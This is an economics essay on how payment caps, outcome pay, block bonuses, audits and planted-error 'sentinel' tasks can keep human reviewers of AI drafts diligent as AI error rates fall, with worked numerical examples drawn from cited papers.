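| 15 only | 28.4 | 3.5% | 1.001 |
| 13 or more | 2.54 | 39.8% | 1.009 |
| 12 or more | 1.59 | 64.8% | 1.028 |
| 11 or more | 1.29 | 83.6% | 1.076 |
| 10 or more | 1.27 | 93.9% | 1.191 |

The contract in the top row has the smallest average pay, and the one in the bottom row has the smallest cap. If the client also paid for a score of 9, the necessary payment would go back up to 1.47, because a careless provider is more likely than a careful one to score exactly 9. For a cap of 2, which falls between two rows, the best contract pays 2 for a score of 13 or more and 0.89 for a score of 12.

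The smallest cap depends on the total variation distance, which takes in every result that effort makes more likely, while the smallest average pay depends only on the result with the highest likelihood ratio, however rare. Saig and colleagues consider the contract that pays only for a perfect score impractical, because with more test cases a perfect score becomes exponentially rarer and the payment for it grows to match. An agent with even a slight dislike of risk would value such a lottery at less than its average payout.

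The bottom row isn't very attractive either, unless the client can't pay more than 1.27. Compared with the row above, it lowers the largest payment by about 0.02 but raises average pay by about 0.115.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, find a similar trade-off in data from real language models. A customer wants a firm to answer with its largest model, Llama-2-70B, but the firm could secretly use a smaller one. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, and pay may never fall as the grade rises. The contract that minimizes average pay costs $4.19 per million tokens on average, and its largest payment is $10.60. The contract that minimizes the largest payment lowers it to $6.16 but raises average pay to $4.73.

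They also prove that when the only results are pass and fail, a single contract is best by both measures, so the principal in the running example doesn't have to choose between them. Raising the cap can't bring the average pay below 12.25, because no result is better evidence of a review than a right answer.

### When the client misjudges the odds

All of this assumes that the principal knows both distributions. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig and colleagues also simulate clients who have to estimate them, using records of how the accuracy of real classifiers improves with more training data. Clients lose a little if they underestimate the accuracy that a given amount of data will bring, but they can lose nearly everything if they overestimate it even slightly. The pass mark is then too high for the work to be worthwhile for the provider, who uses the smallest dataset available. A principal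 who is unsure of the distributions should therefore set the pass mark a bit low or the payment a bit high.

In more than 85% of the cases that Saig and colleagues simulated, the contract with the smallest cap was a simple pass mark. Requiring a simple contract generally raised the cap by less than 1%. Pass marks are not always optimal when the agent has many effort levels, however, and finding the best all-or-nothing contract is computationally hard in general.

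### Risk aversion and money that the principal cannot keep

The all-or-nothing form also depends on the agent being risk neutral. *Moral hazard with bounded payments* (Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels, 2008) studies a risk-averse agent whose pay must stay between a floor and a cap. Such an agent values extra money less when pay is already high, so concentrating the whole reward on a few results is wasteful. Instead, pay rises gradually with the strength of the evidence of effort, except that the principal pays the floor when this rule would give less than the floor, and the cap when it would give more than the cap. With only a floor, the contract looks like a stock option, flat up to some level of performance and rising after that. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) reports that Moroni and Swinkels later corrected the 2008 paper, showing that its result needs an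 extra assumption, similar to a limit on how badly off the agent can be.

Kadan and Swinkels's earlier version shows that raising the minimum payment can lower the worker's pay for some middling results. This happens when the employer wants the same effort as before and the worker is only just willing to stay. The higher minimum weakens the incentive, and the employer restores it by starting the bonus at a higher level of performance and making it rise more steeply from there.

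A principal that can't keep unspent money has no reason to care about average pay. Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, gives the example of government agencies that must return whatever they don't spend. In Wu's model, such a principal hires a forecaster, can pay anything up to a fixed prize, and wants the most precise forecast possible. Wu finds the exact condition on the forecaster's errors under which the best contract, whatever the forecaster's cost of precision, pays the whole prize if the forecast is within a set distance of the truth and nothing otherwise. Normal, Laplace, logistic and uniform errors all satisfy it. The condition is different if the principal keeps the savings. Both conditions hold only when smaller errors are always stronger evidence of precision. This property also made the likelihood-ratio cutoff a pass mark for the classifier.

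### What a review partway through can add

Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, apply a payment cap to an agent who works over a period of length T. Output follows a normal distribution with variance T. Its mean is T if the agent works and 0 if not. Effort costs c per unit of time, where c is between 0 and 1. The principal keeps the output, can pay at most M in total and can't fine the agent. If the principal sees only the total at the end, the total variation distance is 2Φ(√T/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the smallest cap that supports effort is

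M = cT/[2Φ(√T/2) − 1].

With T = 1.5 and c = 0.6, effort costs 0.9 in total and the smallest cap is 1.96. At that cap, the principal must set the pass mark at 0.75, halfway between the two means. A working agent then passes 73% of the time and earns 1.43 on average, while an idle one passes 27% of the time.

A slightly higher cap saves the principal a lot of money. At a cap of 2, the principal can raise the pass mark to about 1.02, and the average pay falls to 1.31. At a cap of 5, the average pay falls to about 1.00. As the cap grows without limit, the average pay approaches 0.9, the cost of effort, and the agent's rent disappears. A contract with a very high cap reverses Mirrlees's scheme by offering an enormous prize for a result so good that an idle agent would almost never achieve it.

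The prize works because results are normally distributed, so the principal can get arbitrarily strong evidence of effort by waiting for a sufficiently extreme result. Cetemen and colleagues show that if the likelihood ratio has a maximum, the rent can't fall below the cost of effort divided by one less than that maximum. A right answer at p = 0.9 is 0.98/0.90 = 1.089 times as likely from a diligent reviewer as from an idle one, and 1/0.089 gives the same rent of 11.25 as before.

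Now suppose the cap is 1.9, slightly too low for a contract with a single check at the end to keep the agent working throughout. Cetemen and colleagues prove that when the cap is just below the minimum for such a contract, one review at a well-chosen date can still get the agent to work, although the principal will sometimes have to stop the project early.

The review helps partly because shorter periods provide more evidence per unit of effort. Halving the period halves the agent's effort, but the total variation distance is still 73% as large. On its own, a period of 0.75 would need a cap of only 1.34, but two separate bonuses of 1.34 would add up to 2.69, well over the cap. So the principal needs a way to reward the early work without using more money.

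That reward is the chance to continue to the second part of the project. An agent who works in that part earns a rent, because the principal can't induce effort without leaving the agent one. The principal can make this rent conditional on the agent doing well in the first part.

The following contract works at a cap of 1.9. The principal reviews output at time 0.25. If it is below 0.125, the project ends and the agent gets nothing. Otherwise the project continues, and the agent gets 1.9 at the end if output after the review is more than about 0.18.

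- After a good review, a working agent passes the final test 83% of the time and an idle one 44% of the time. The difference is worth 0.75 to the agent, which just covers the cost of working for the remaining 1.25. The agent's rent from carrying on is 0.83.
- Before the review, working raises the chance of passing it from 40% to 60%. A 20-point better chance of a rent of 0.83 is worth about 0.163, and the early work costs 0.15.

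So the agent works before the review, and after it if the project goes on. The total payment never exceeds 1.9. Expected output is 1.0 instead of 1.5, because even a working agent fails the review 40% of the time, and the principal's expected profit is only about 0.05. But without the review, the agent would not work.

The best contract uses up to four outcomes, depending on how well the review goes. After the worst results, the principal ends the project without pay. After better results, the agent continues with a hard pass mark. After still better results, the agent continues with an easy pass mark, which leaves a larger rent. After exceptional results, the principal may pay the full M at once and excuse the agent from the remaining work, because time off is the only reward left once the maximum payment has been promised.

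When the cap is 2, just above the minimum, Cetemen and colleagues find that the best review date is 1.09 out of 1.5, which raises the principal's payoff from 0.195 to 0.239. A very early review is worse than none because it reveals almost nothing about effort, while a very late one leaves hardly any future work to use as a reward. With a cap of 5, a review at any date lowers the principal's payoff, because a single large prize at the end already gets effort cheaply. The principal can sometimes do better than with a fixed date by drawing the date at random and keeping it secret. If the agent chooses effort only once before the review, two possible dates are enough.

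The numbers above assume that the agent works for all of each part or not at all. Cetemen and colleagues also consider an agent who can ease off partway through. An easy pass mark then no longer works, because the agent can slack a bit at the end and still probably pass. The principal has to make the final test harder, which reduces the rent. In the contract above, the largest rent available after the review would fall from 0.83 to 0.56. The early work requires at least 0.76, so that particular contract would no longer work.

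The contract also requires the principal to end the project after a bad review, even though the principal would then prefer to continue it. If the agent continued with a hard pass mark, the principal would make about 0.18 from the rest of the project. An agent who expects the principal to continue anyway has less reason to work before the review.

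## Why does outcome pay become unaffordable as the base success rate approaches one?

At a base success rate of 0.99, a diligent reviewer finds eight of the ten errors in every thousand drafts. The principal can't tell which eight answers the reviewer corrected, so it has to pay the bonus of 125 on all 998 correct answers. It pays 124,750 in total for work that cost the reviewer 1,000 and saved the principal 8,000.

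The threshold bonus, c/[(1 − p)d], doubles each time the software's error rate, 1 − p, halves. It therefore exceeds any fixed sum before p reaches one, and this unlimited growth is called incentive collapse.

A principal with a payment cap M can afford the bonus only while p is at most

1 − c/(dM).

With a cap of 50, the reviewer stops reading drafts once p exceeds 0.975. Doubling the cap to 100 raises that limit to 0.9875, which only halves the error rate below which the reviewer stops reading. An expected budget of 50 per draft stops being enough at almost the same value of p as a cap of 50, because the principal pays the bonus on nearly every draft.

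If the reviewer can choose any amount of effort, as with the cost of e² in the second section, effort falls gradually as p rises instead of stopping at a cutoff. A bonus of 12.5 induces half of full effort at p = 0.9 but only a twentieth of full effort at p = 0.99.

Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". He also recommends making inspection faster or easier, which in the formula means lowering c or raising d. Lowering c can help a lot, since a tool that let reviewers check with a tenth of the effort would fully offset a tenfold fall in errors. Raising d from 80% to 100%, so that reviewers caught every error, would cut the required bonus by only a fifth.

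### The collapse theorem and its assumptions

Bastani and Cachon named this problem in their 2025 paper "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox". Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a theorem about linear pay, then prove a second theorem about more general pay.

Both theorems assume that the software errs with probability 1 − p and that the agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. The cost of effort is increasing, differentiable and convex. The probability of catching an error, q(e), is increasing, differentiable and concave, and reaches 1 at full effort. The agent's utility from money is strictly increasing, differentiable and concave, which allows for risk aversion. All tasks are alike, and the agent makes the same effort on each. The agent knows the payment rule, the error rate and the function q. The principal can't fine the agent.

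Pay can depend only on which answers in a batch proved right and on independent randomness. That still allows many schemes, including a bonus for each right answer, random spot checks of ordinary answers, a bonus for average accuracy, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers.

The first theorem concerns a risk-neutral agent whose pay is linear in the number of right answers. To keep effort above some fixed positive level, the principal must pay on average at least

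C/(1 − p),

where the constant C depends on that level of effort. The running example has only two effort levels, but its average pay grows at the same rate.

The second theorem covers any pay rule under which one more right answer never lowers pay, and it allows the agent to be risk averse. Average pay must then be at least the amount of money whose utility is C log[1/(1 − p)]. For a risk-neutral agent, this lower bound triples as the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while the linear bound rises a hundredfold.

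Yin and colleagues' proof of the second theorem requires one payment rule to work for every base success rate p, which narrows the result considerably. Let w(x) be the average payment when a fraction x of answers is right, and suppose for simplicity that the agent is risk neutral. A little more effort raises accuracy by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so it is worthwhile only if the slope of w at that accuracy is at least a constant divided by 1 − p. Because the same rule must meet this condition for every p, its slope must be at least C/(1 − x) at every accuracy x, and integrating this bound gives the logarithm.

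If the principal writes a new pay rule each time the software improves, pay has to rise steeply with accuracy at only one accuracy level. Yin and colleagues say their result covers any scheme based only on accuracy, but their proof covers fewer schemes. Paying for whole blocks of drafts, and making the blocks larger as errors become rarer, avoids the bound.

Outcome pay becomes unaffordable partly because the principal cannot fine the reviewer. If fines were allowed, the principal would pay only 1 on average at any p. But the smallest sufficient fine rises from 11.25 at p = 0.9 to 123.75 at p = 0.99, so the reviewer would need more and more money to be able to pay it.

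### How a better tool can leave the principal worse off

With a review, the principal's cost per draft in the running example is the loss from errors the reviewer misses, at 1,000 each, plus the reviewer's average pay:

200(1 − p) + 1 + 1.25p/(1 − p).

Without a review it is 1,000(1 − p).

| Base success rate p | Loss from missed errors | Average pay | Total with review | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
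| 0.90 | 20 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 16 | 15.4 | 31.4 | 80 |
| 0.94 | 12 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 60 |
| 0.96 | 8 | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40 |
| 0.97 | 6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 30 |

The principal's total cost with review is lowest, at 31.4, when the software is right about 92% of the time (p = 0.92). Above that, each improvement in the software adds more to the reviewer's pay than it saves in missed errors. At about p = 0.961 the principal stops using review, and the cost then falls again as the software improves. It gets back down to 31.4 when the software is right about 96.9% of the time.

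A principal with a tool at 0.92 would therefore refuse a free upgrade to 0.96, but would accept one to 0.97 and dismiss the reviewer. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists these responses: firms may hold back advanced AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, even when people and AI working together would give the organization the best results.

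The last upgrade, from p = 0.96 to 0.97, lowers the principal's cost per draft from 39 to 30 but raises the two parties' combined cost from 9 to 30. At 0.96, the combined cost consists of missed errors and the reviewer's effort, and the principal also pays the reviewer 30 in rent. At 0.97, nobody reads the drafts, and the whole cost comes from errors. The reviewer's rent rises with every improvement up to p = 0.961 and then falls to zero. Colliard and Zhao also find that better AI raises workers' rents, because success becomes more likely even when the worker shirks.

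The problem is milder if both sides can see how the drafts differ. The first section's mixture of routine and doubtful drafts has an overall success rate of 0.9. There, the principal can send out the routine drafts unread and pay only for reviews of the doubtful ones. The bonus is then about 2.7, and the total cost per draft is about 26.9 instead of 32.3. Cachon accordingly puts great value on people who know when to let the AI take a task.

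Before Bastani and Cachon, economists had found a different way that better AI can hurt a firm. Stanford GSB (2020) describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which employees are more attentive when they have the authority to decide. Improving the AI can hurt the firm if people then make less effort. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), workers in the model stop gathering information when the AI usually makes the decision, and the firm may respond by leaving decisions to people or by investing less in the AI's reliability. The chance to decide motivates these workers, so the firm can restore their effort by giving them back authority. The reviewer in the running example, however, already has the last word on every draft and still needs the bonus.

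*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited capacity among projects and can take on more projects by spending less effort on each. In this model, a larger AI always improves the joint output of worker and AI if the worker judges the AI correctly, but it can lower output if the worker overrates the AI and withdraws too much effort.

In the running example, the principal loses from a better tool even though the reviewer knows p exactly. Mistaken beliefs would change the bonus needed to get a review. At p = 0.9, a reviewer who believes the drafts are right 95% of the time needs a bonus of 25 instead of 12.5, while one who believes 80% needs only 6.25. Correcting the first reviewer would save the principal money, but correcting the second would cost the principal more. Qi and Wang likewise find that a firm may not profit from correcting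 workers who underrate the AI, because their extra effort partly offsets the difference between what they want and what the firm wants.

### When the review isn't worth doing

Reviewing also stops, even without an incentive problem, when errors are too rare to justify the effort. In the running example, that happens only at error rates below 0.125%. Because effort is hidden and fines are banned, the principal gives up on reviewing once the error rate falls to 3.9%, about thirty times higher.

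An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows the other kind of stopping. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed drafts written by AI and could look up individual lines of companies' financial statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line therefore saves time only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the experimenters told the model the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, and it switched between the two near that threshold.

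The instructions had already charged the model for the full damage of an escaped error. If it stops checking at an error rate of 3%, that is the right choice given those costs, and a larger bonus would only pay for reviews that aren't worth the time. An employer who sees reviewers passing drafts unread should therefore first ask whether reading them is worth the effort, given how much the employer values avoiding an error.

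### Rewards for catching errors

The running example takes the error rate as given. In some settings, though, the errors come from someone who can choose to cheat and who responds to how carefully others check. This can happen on blockchains, which are shared ledgers with no central authority, when one party posts the result of a computation and others are supposed to verify it.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states the verifier's dilemma as a theorem. It assumes that a verifier can report only "success" or "fail", that an honest result always passes an honest check, and that checking has a positive cost. Under these assumptions, no system of payments can produce a stable outcome in which the party posting the result is always honest and the verifiers always check.

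If every result is honest, a verifier who checks always reports success. A verifier who reports success without checking gets the same pay without the effort. This is the case p = 1, where effort does not affect the outcome and so no bonus can motivate it. Once the verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again.

A reward for catching cheats can make cheating rarer but can't eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues observe that as the share of cheats approaches zero, a bounded reward can no longer cover the cost of checking.

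*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain. An aggregator puts up a stake and posts the results to the main blockchain, and validators usually have seven days to challenge them. A validator who proves an error receives half the aggregator's stake, and one who challenges wrongly loses their own stake.

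In Landis's numerical example, scaled so that a search costs the validator 1, each stake is 24 and an undetected cheat gains the aggregator 576. If the aggregator is always honest, the validator won't search, so the intended outcome is unstable. Instead, the aggregator can cheat one time in twelve while the validator searches 24 times in 25. A search then wins 12 with probability 1/12, which just covers its cost. Cheating gains 576 with probability 1/25 and loses 24 otherwise, so the aggregator also breaks even. Landis has the aggregator honest about 70% of the time, but a validator facing that much cheating would do better to search every time, so those frequencies wouldn't last. Doubling the aggregator's stake halves the rate of cheating to one in 24, but no finite stake eliminates it.

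Landis notes that people also run validators for other reasons. For example, frequent users may want to be sure their own transactions are safe. Similarly, an employer could offer a smaller bonus to reviewers who care about getting answers right.

Paying the reviewer for catching errors, rather than for right answers, can eliminate the rent. Suppose the principal keeps the original draft and pays only when the reviewer turns a wrong draft into a right answer. An idle reviewer then earns nothing. At p = 0.9, a diligent reviewer corrects 8% of drafts, so a payment of 12.5 per correction gives average pay of 1, which equals the cost of effort. As the software improves, the principal can keep average pay at 1 by raising the payment per correction. Yin and colleagues' theorems don't apply because pay now depends on whether the draft was wrong as well as on whether the final answer is right.

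The size of each payment still grows without limit. At p = 0.999 the reviewer receives 1,250 for one draft in 1,250 on average, and has a 37% chance of earning nothing after reading 1,250 drafts. The payment cap M therefore rules out reviews when the base success rate is above 1 − c/(dM), the same limit as before. A reviewer paid this way also has no reason to want the software to improve, and one who can influence the drafts has a reason to make them worse.

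### When later reviewers repair mistakes

*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) shows why adding a second reviewer to make up for a careless one makes the first harder to motivate. In Ye's model, an analyst writes an initial report, and effort raises the probability that it is right by Δ₀. Later reviewers, who can't see the analyst's effort, may change the report as they pass it along. A right report is still right at the end with probability S, which Ye calls preservation, and a wrong one ends up right with probability R, which Ye calls repair.

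Effort can affect the final decision only by making the first report more likely to be right. It therefore raises the probability of a right final decision by

Δ₀(S − R).

Suppose a second reviewer in the running example never spoils a right answer (S = 1) and corrects 80% of the errors that the first reviewer leaves (R = 0.8). At p = 0.9, the first reviewer's effort gain falls from 0.08 to 0.016, and the bonus needed to motivate effort rises from 12.5 to 62.5. The second reviewer weakens the first reviewer's incentive by as much as software with a fifth as many errors would.

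If the first reviewer works, the second reviewer sees drafts that are right 98% of the time and also needs a bonus of 62.5. Paying both on the final answer costs the principal about 124.5 per draft instead of 12.25, and the second review reduces the expected loss from errors by only 16.

If the principal has a record of the first report, the simplest solution is to pay the first reviewer according to whether that report was right. The effort gain is again 0.08. Ye is interested in cases where the organization lacks part of this record, either because nobody kept the first report or because nobody establishes the truth.

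In the second case the organization can pay the analyst if the final decision agrees with the first report. A right report survives with probability S, while a wrong one survives with probability 1 − R, so effort raises the probability of agreement by

Δ₀(S + R − 1).

With S = 1 and R = 0.8 this is 0.064, and the bonus is about 15.6. Ye proves that when effort raises the probability of both a right final decision and agreement, paying for agreement needs a bonus no larger than paying for a right final decision exactly when R is at least one half. Strong later review makes agreement good evidence, because mistakes rarely survive it. If later reviewers copy the first report (R = 0), agreement is certain, so paying for it gives no incentive. Paying for a right final decision then works as if there had been no later review.

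Ye treats the later reviewers' behaviour as fixed when the analyst secretly slacks, which is reasonable if they can't see effort. The result would change if they could see something effort affects, such as the analyst's notes or the time spent. Agreement pay also can't prevent incentive collapse, because its effort gain is at most Δ₀, the gain in the first report's accuracy, and in the running example Δ₀ shrinks towards zero as the software improves.

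### Paying for a whole block of drafts

When a principal can see only whether answers are right, the best response to incentive collapse is to pay for answers in batches instead of one at a time. If the base success rate p is 0.9, an idle reviewer gets a single answer right 90% of the time but gets ten out of ten right only 35% of the time. A diligent reviewer gets all ten right 82% of the time.

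Let the principal pay a single bonus for a clean block of n answers and nothing otherwise. The bonus has to cover the cost of reviewing all n drafts:

bonus × [(p + Δ)ⁿ − pⁿ] ≥ nc.

The reviewer could also read only some of the drafts, but this is never the best choice. Each review multiplies the chance of a clean block by the same factor, so it is worth more the more of the other drafts the reviewer reads. Reading all of them or none is therefore best, and the average pay per draft comes to

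c / {1 − [p/(p + Δ)]ⁿ}.

At p = 0.9, a bonus of about 21.3 for getting all ten answers right leads the reviewer to read every draft. The average pay per draft is about 1.74, compared with 12.25 when the principal pays for each answer separately.

If the block stays at ten drafts, outcome pay still becomes unaffordable as errors become rarer. At p = 0.99 the average pay per draft is back up to 12.9, and each further tenfold fall in the error rate raises it about tenfold. The principal therefore has to lengthen the block as p rises. A natural length is 1/(1 − p) drafts, which contain one error on average.

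| Base success rate p | Average pay per draft, paid singly | Average pay per draft, blocks of 10 | Block of 1/(1 − p) drafts | Bonus for that block | Average pay per draft in that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.25 | 1.74 | 10 | 21.3 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 124.75 | 12.9 | 100 | 221 | 1.81 |
| 0.999 | 1,249.75 | 125 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 1.82 |

With blocks of this length, the average pay per draft never exceeds about 1.82. Paying by the block also works in Yin and colleagues' setting. In their example, effort e catches an error with probability e and costs e²/2. If the software errs 1% of the time, a principal who pays for single answers needs average pay of about 50 per answer to induce an effort of 0.5. A single bonus of about 82 for a clean block of 100 answers induces the same effort for an average of about 0.5 per answer. The average stays near 0.5 as errors become rarer if the principal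 lengthens the block to match.

Longer blocks also let the principal forgive a few mistakes. At p = 0.9 and 100 drafts, a diligent reviewer leaves two errors on average and an idle one leaves ten. A bonus of about 117.5 for at most three errors induces a full review. A diligent reviewer earns it 86% of the time, so average pay is about 1.01 per draft, almost equal to the cost of effort. If the principal allows four errors, the reviewer gains by skipping the last few drafts unless the bonus rises to about 141.5. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) study principals with similarly rich data about an agent's action, and ask why real contracts are simpler than standard models predict.

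Paying one bonus for a block of drafts doesn't help if the payment cap applies to the whole bonus. Reviewing one draft can raise the probability of any set of results by at most Δ, so reviewing n drafts can raise it by at most nΔ. Since the reviews cost nc, the bonus must be at least c/Δ for a block of any length. A principal who can pay at most 50 at a time therefore still can't induce a review of every draft once p exceeds 0.975. If the principal could instead pay 50 for each draft in a batch of 100, the cap for the batch would be 5,000, well above the single bonus of 221 required at p = 0.99. Pooling therefore helps principals whose average budget is limited and those who can combine small payments into a large one.

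The calculation also assumes that the reviewer doesn't learn how the block is going until it ends. Suppose instead that in the block of ten at p = 0.9, the reviewer learns after each draft whether the answer was right. One wrong answer forfeits the bonus, so the reviewer then stops working. The reviewer also works less before anything goes wrong. With the bonus of 21.3, the reviewer's best plan is to pass the first three drafts unread and review the rest only if those three turn out right. On average the reviewer then reads fewer than five of the ten drafts.

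Raising the bonus to about 25 stops the reviewer from idling early in the block. The reviewer then reads every draft until the first error gets through, which is about nine of the ten drafts on average. After that, no bonus for a clean block can keep the reviewer working. Average pay is about 2.04 per draft, still far below 12.25, so feedback makes blocks more expensive but doesn't bring back incentive collapse.

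The other conditions are harder to meet. A diligent reviewer fails to produce a clean block of 1/(1 − p) drafts about 18% of the time. At p = 0.999 that means reading 1,000 drafts for nothing, and few people would accept that risk without extra pay. The errors must also be reasonably independent. At p = 0.9, if an outdated source document makes all ten drafts wrong in a tenth of blocks and the rest are clean, an idle reviewer has a clean block 90% of the time instead of 35%.

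The principal also has to verify every answer in the block, which is free in the running example. At p = 0.999 the principal must verify 1,000 answers before each payment. If verifying an answer costs about as much as reviewing a draft, the principal might as well have done the reviews. The principal could verify a random 100 instead, but these contain only a tenth of an error on average even if the reviewer is idle. The bonus for a clean sample then rises to about 13,300, and average pay per draft rises from 1.82 to about 13. Random checks of ordinary answers become less informative as the software improves, because nearly all the answers they cover were right before review.

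## Which random audits give an incentive that does not depend on the base success rate?

Suppose the principal audits a random 5% of drafts and pays a bonus only when the reviewer passes the audit. If the principal re-checks the finished answer, the audit can expose an idle reviewer only when the software has made a mistake, so the incentive weakens as the software improves. The incentive does not weaken in this way if the principal instead inspects whether the reviewer did the work, or replaces the draft with one it already knows to be wrong (a sentinel task).

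| Audit of 5% of drafts | Bonus at p = 0.9 | Bonus at p = 0.99 | Bonus at p = 0.999 | Average pay per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-check the finished answer | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 12.25, 124.75, 1,249.75 |
| Inspect the effort itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Planted errors only | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Planted errors and clean controls | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.25 |

### Re-checking finished answers

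Suppose the principal re-checks a share a of the finished answers. An idle reviewer fails only when the draft was wrong, and a diligent reviewer would have corrected that draft with probability d. Effort therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by a(1 − p)d, so the bonus has to be c/[a(1 − p)d]. The required bonus grows without limit as p, the probability that the draft is right, approaches one.

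The audit rate does not affect average pay. At a rate of 5%, the bonus is 20 times as large as it would be with full checking, but the principal pays it a twentieth as often. Checking fewer answers saves only the cost of the checks. Paying a wage on every draft and withholding it when a re-check finds an error would cost much more. At p = 0.99 the wage would have to be 2,500, and a diligent reviewer would collect it on almost every draft.

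Mixing in questions the principal has already answered, and paying reviewers for getting them right, doesn't by itself remove the dependence on the base success rate. If reviewers see the software's usual draft, an idle one who passes it still earns the bonus with probability p, the chance that the draft is right. Yin and colleagues' collapse theorem covers schemes with such questions.

### Inspecting the effort itself

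Suppose instead that the principal can tell from a review whether the reviewer did the work. An idle reviewer fails every inspection, whether the draft was right or wrong. Effort raises the chance of earning the bonus by the inspection rate a, so the bonus is c/a at any p.

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, apply this to companies that may skip costly safety measures. An inspection shows whether the company followed the measures and nothing else about its work. The company loses its pay if an inspection finds a violation or if an accident happens. If skipping the measures causes an accident with probability h, it follows from their model that the pay must be at least

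cost of the measures / (h + a − ha).

Without inspections, the required pay is the cost of the measures divided by h, the probability that skipping them causes an accident, so it grows without limit as accidents become rarer. Suppose the measures cost 1, skipping them causes an accident once in 1,000 times, and the work is worth at most 500 to the principal. The company would need to be paid 1,000 to follow the rules, which is more than the work is worth. With a 10% inspection rate, pay of about 9.9 is enough, and the required pay never exceeds 10 however rare accidents become.

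Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, let the principal inspect any of the agent's possible actions at a price. The principal pays for success, and may withhold the payment only if an inspection catches the agent doing something other than the agreed action. In their example, success is worth 1 and the agent has three options:

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
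|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10% |
| Make a half-hearted attempt | 0.10 | 50% |
| Do the job properly | 0.35 | 100% |

Without inspections, the principal must pay 0.5 to get the job done properly, and keeps 0.5. Always inspecting whether the agent did the job properly costs 0.1 but lets the principal pay only 0.35, so it keeps 0.55. Ezra and his co-authors suggest inspecting with probability 3/7 and still paying 0.35, which would leave the principal about 0.607.

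Those last numbers are not quite right, because the agent would do nothing. Doing the job costs 0.35 and pays 0.35, so the agent gains nothing from it. An agent who does nothing still succeeds 10% of the time and escapes inspection 4/7 of the time, for an average gain of 0.02. If the principal instead inspects with probability 1/3 and pays 0.375, the agent gains 0.025 from each of the three actions and is just willing to do the job properly. The principal keeps about 0.592, so random inspection still beats certain inspection, as Ezra and colleagues intended to show.

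Applied to the reviewer, their rule pays for every right answer unless an inspection finds that the reviewer was idle. The bonus is c/(Δ + ap). With a 5% inspection rate, it is 8 at p = 0.9, 17.4 at p = 0.99 and 19.7 at p = 0.999, and it never exceeds 20. The incentives from outcome pay and inspection add up, with outcome pay providing most of the total when errors are common and inspection providing most of it when they are rare.

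This rule is more expensive than the one in the table, under which the principal pays 20 only for inspected reviews and so pays 1 on average. Ezra and colleagues exclude payments that depend on being inspected because they make the problem trivial: the principal could inspect almost never, promise an enormous payment when it does, and keep nearly all the gains. They doubt that an agent would accept pay that is so unlikely to arrive. Capping payments at M also limits this scheme, because the inspection rate must then be at least c/M.

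A reviewer's effort is hard to inspect because it consists of attention. A log can record how long the reviewer had a draft open, but a reviewer who knows about the log can leave the draft open without reading it. Inspection is better suited to work that leaves a trace, such as running a safety test.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues change what the reviewer sees so that the principal does not have to observe attention. The principal randomly makes each task a sentinel task with probability ρ, the sentinel rate. On a sentinel task, the software shows a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the principal knows. On any other task, the reviewer sees the software's normal draft. The reviewer earns a bonus b only for answering a sentinel task correctly, and the bonus can be larger for harder tasks.

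The reviewer knows ρ and the bonus but chooses how hard to work before learning which tasks are sentinels. The other assumptions are those of the collapse theorem, where c(e) is the cost of effort, q(e) is the probability of catching an error and μ is the reviewer's utility from money.

If no pay is worth zero, effort e brings the reviewer an expected payoff of

ρμ(b)q(e) − c(e).

The extra benefit of effort shrinks as effort rises and its extra cost doesn't, so the reviewer keeps adding effort until the two are equal:

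ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e).

This is the condition in Yin and colleagues' theorem. They omit the proof, describing it as a minor modification of the one for the collapse theorem. Under outcome pay, extra effort matters only when the draft is wrong, so the left-hand side has a factor of 1 − p. A sentinel draft is always wrong, so the modification replaces that factor with ρ, which the principal chooses. In effect, the principal pays only for tasks with a base success rate of zero.

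The theorem also states that the reviewer makes at least some minimum effort above zero for any bonus, including zero. This is too strong, because the reviewer makes no effort unless ρμ(b)q′(0) exceeds c′(0). In an earlier example, where the reviewer has a 0.8e chance of catching an error and a cost of e + e², a sentinel rate of 5% induces no effort until the bonus exceeds 25. But that threshold does not change as the software improves.

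In Yin and colleagues' example, where q(e) = e and effort costs e²/2, a risk-neutral reviewer's effort is ρb, capped at 1. With ρ = 0.05 and a bonus of 10, the reviewer exerts effort 0.5 and earns 0.25 per task on average. Paying for single right answers cost about 50 per task to get the same effort at an error rate of 1%. The principal may also pay a fixed amount for each task, and each sentinel costs something to prepare, but neither cost rises with p.

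With the running example's two effort levels, the incentive per task is ρd times the bonus, so the bonus is c/(ρd), or 25 at ρ = 0.05. A diligent reviewer earns it on 4% of tasks, for average pay of 1, and an idle reviewer who passes every draft earns nothing, so the reviewer has no rent. Paying only for corrections of the software's own mistakes also eliminated the rent, but the payment per correction had to grow as mistakes became rarer. With planted errors it does not have to grow, because the principal decides how common they are.

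### A reviewer who flags everything

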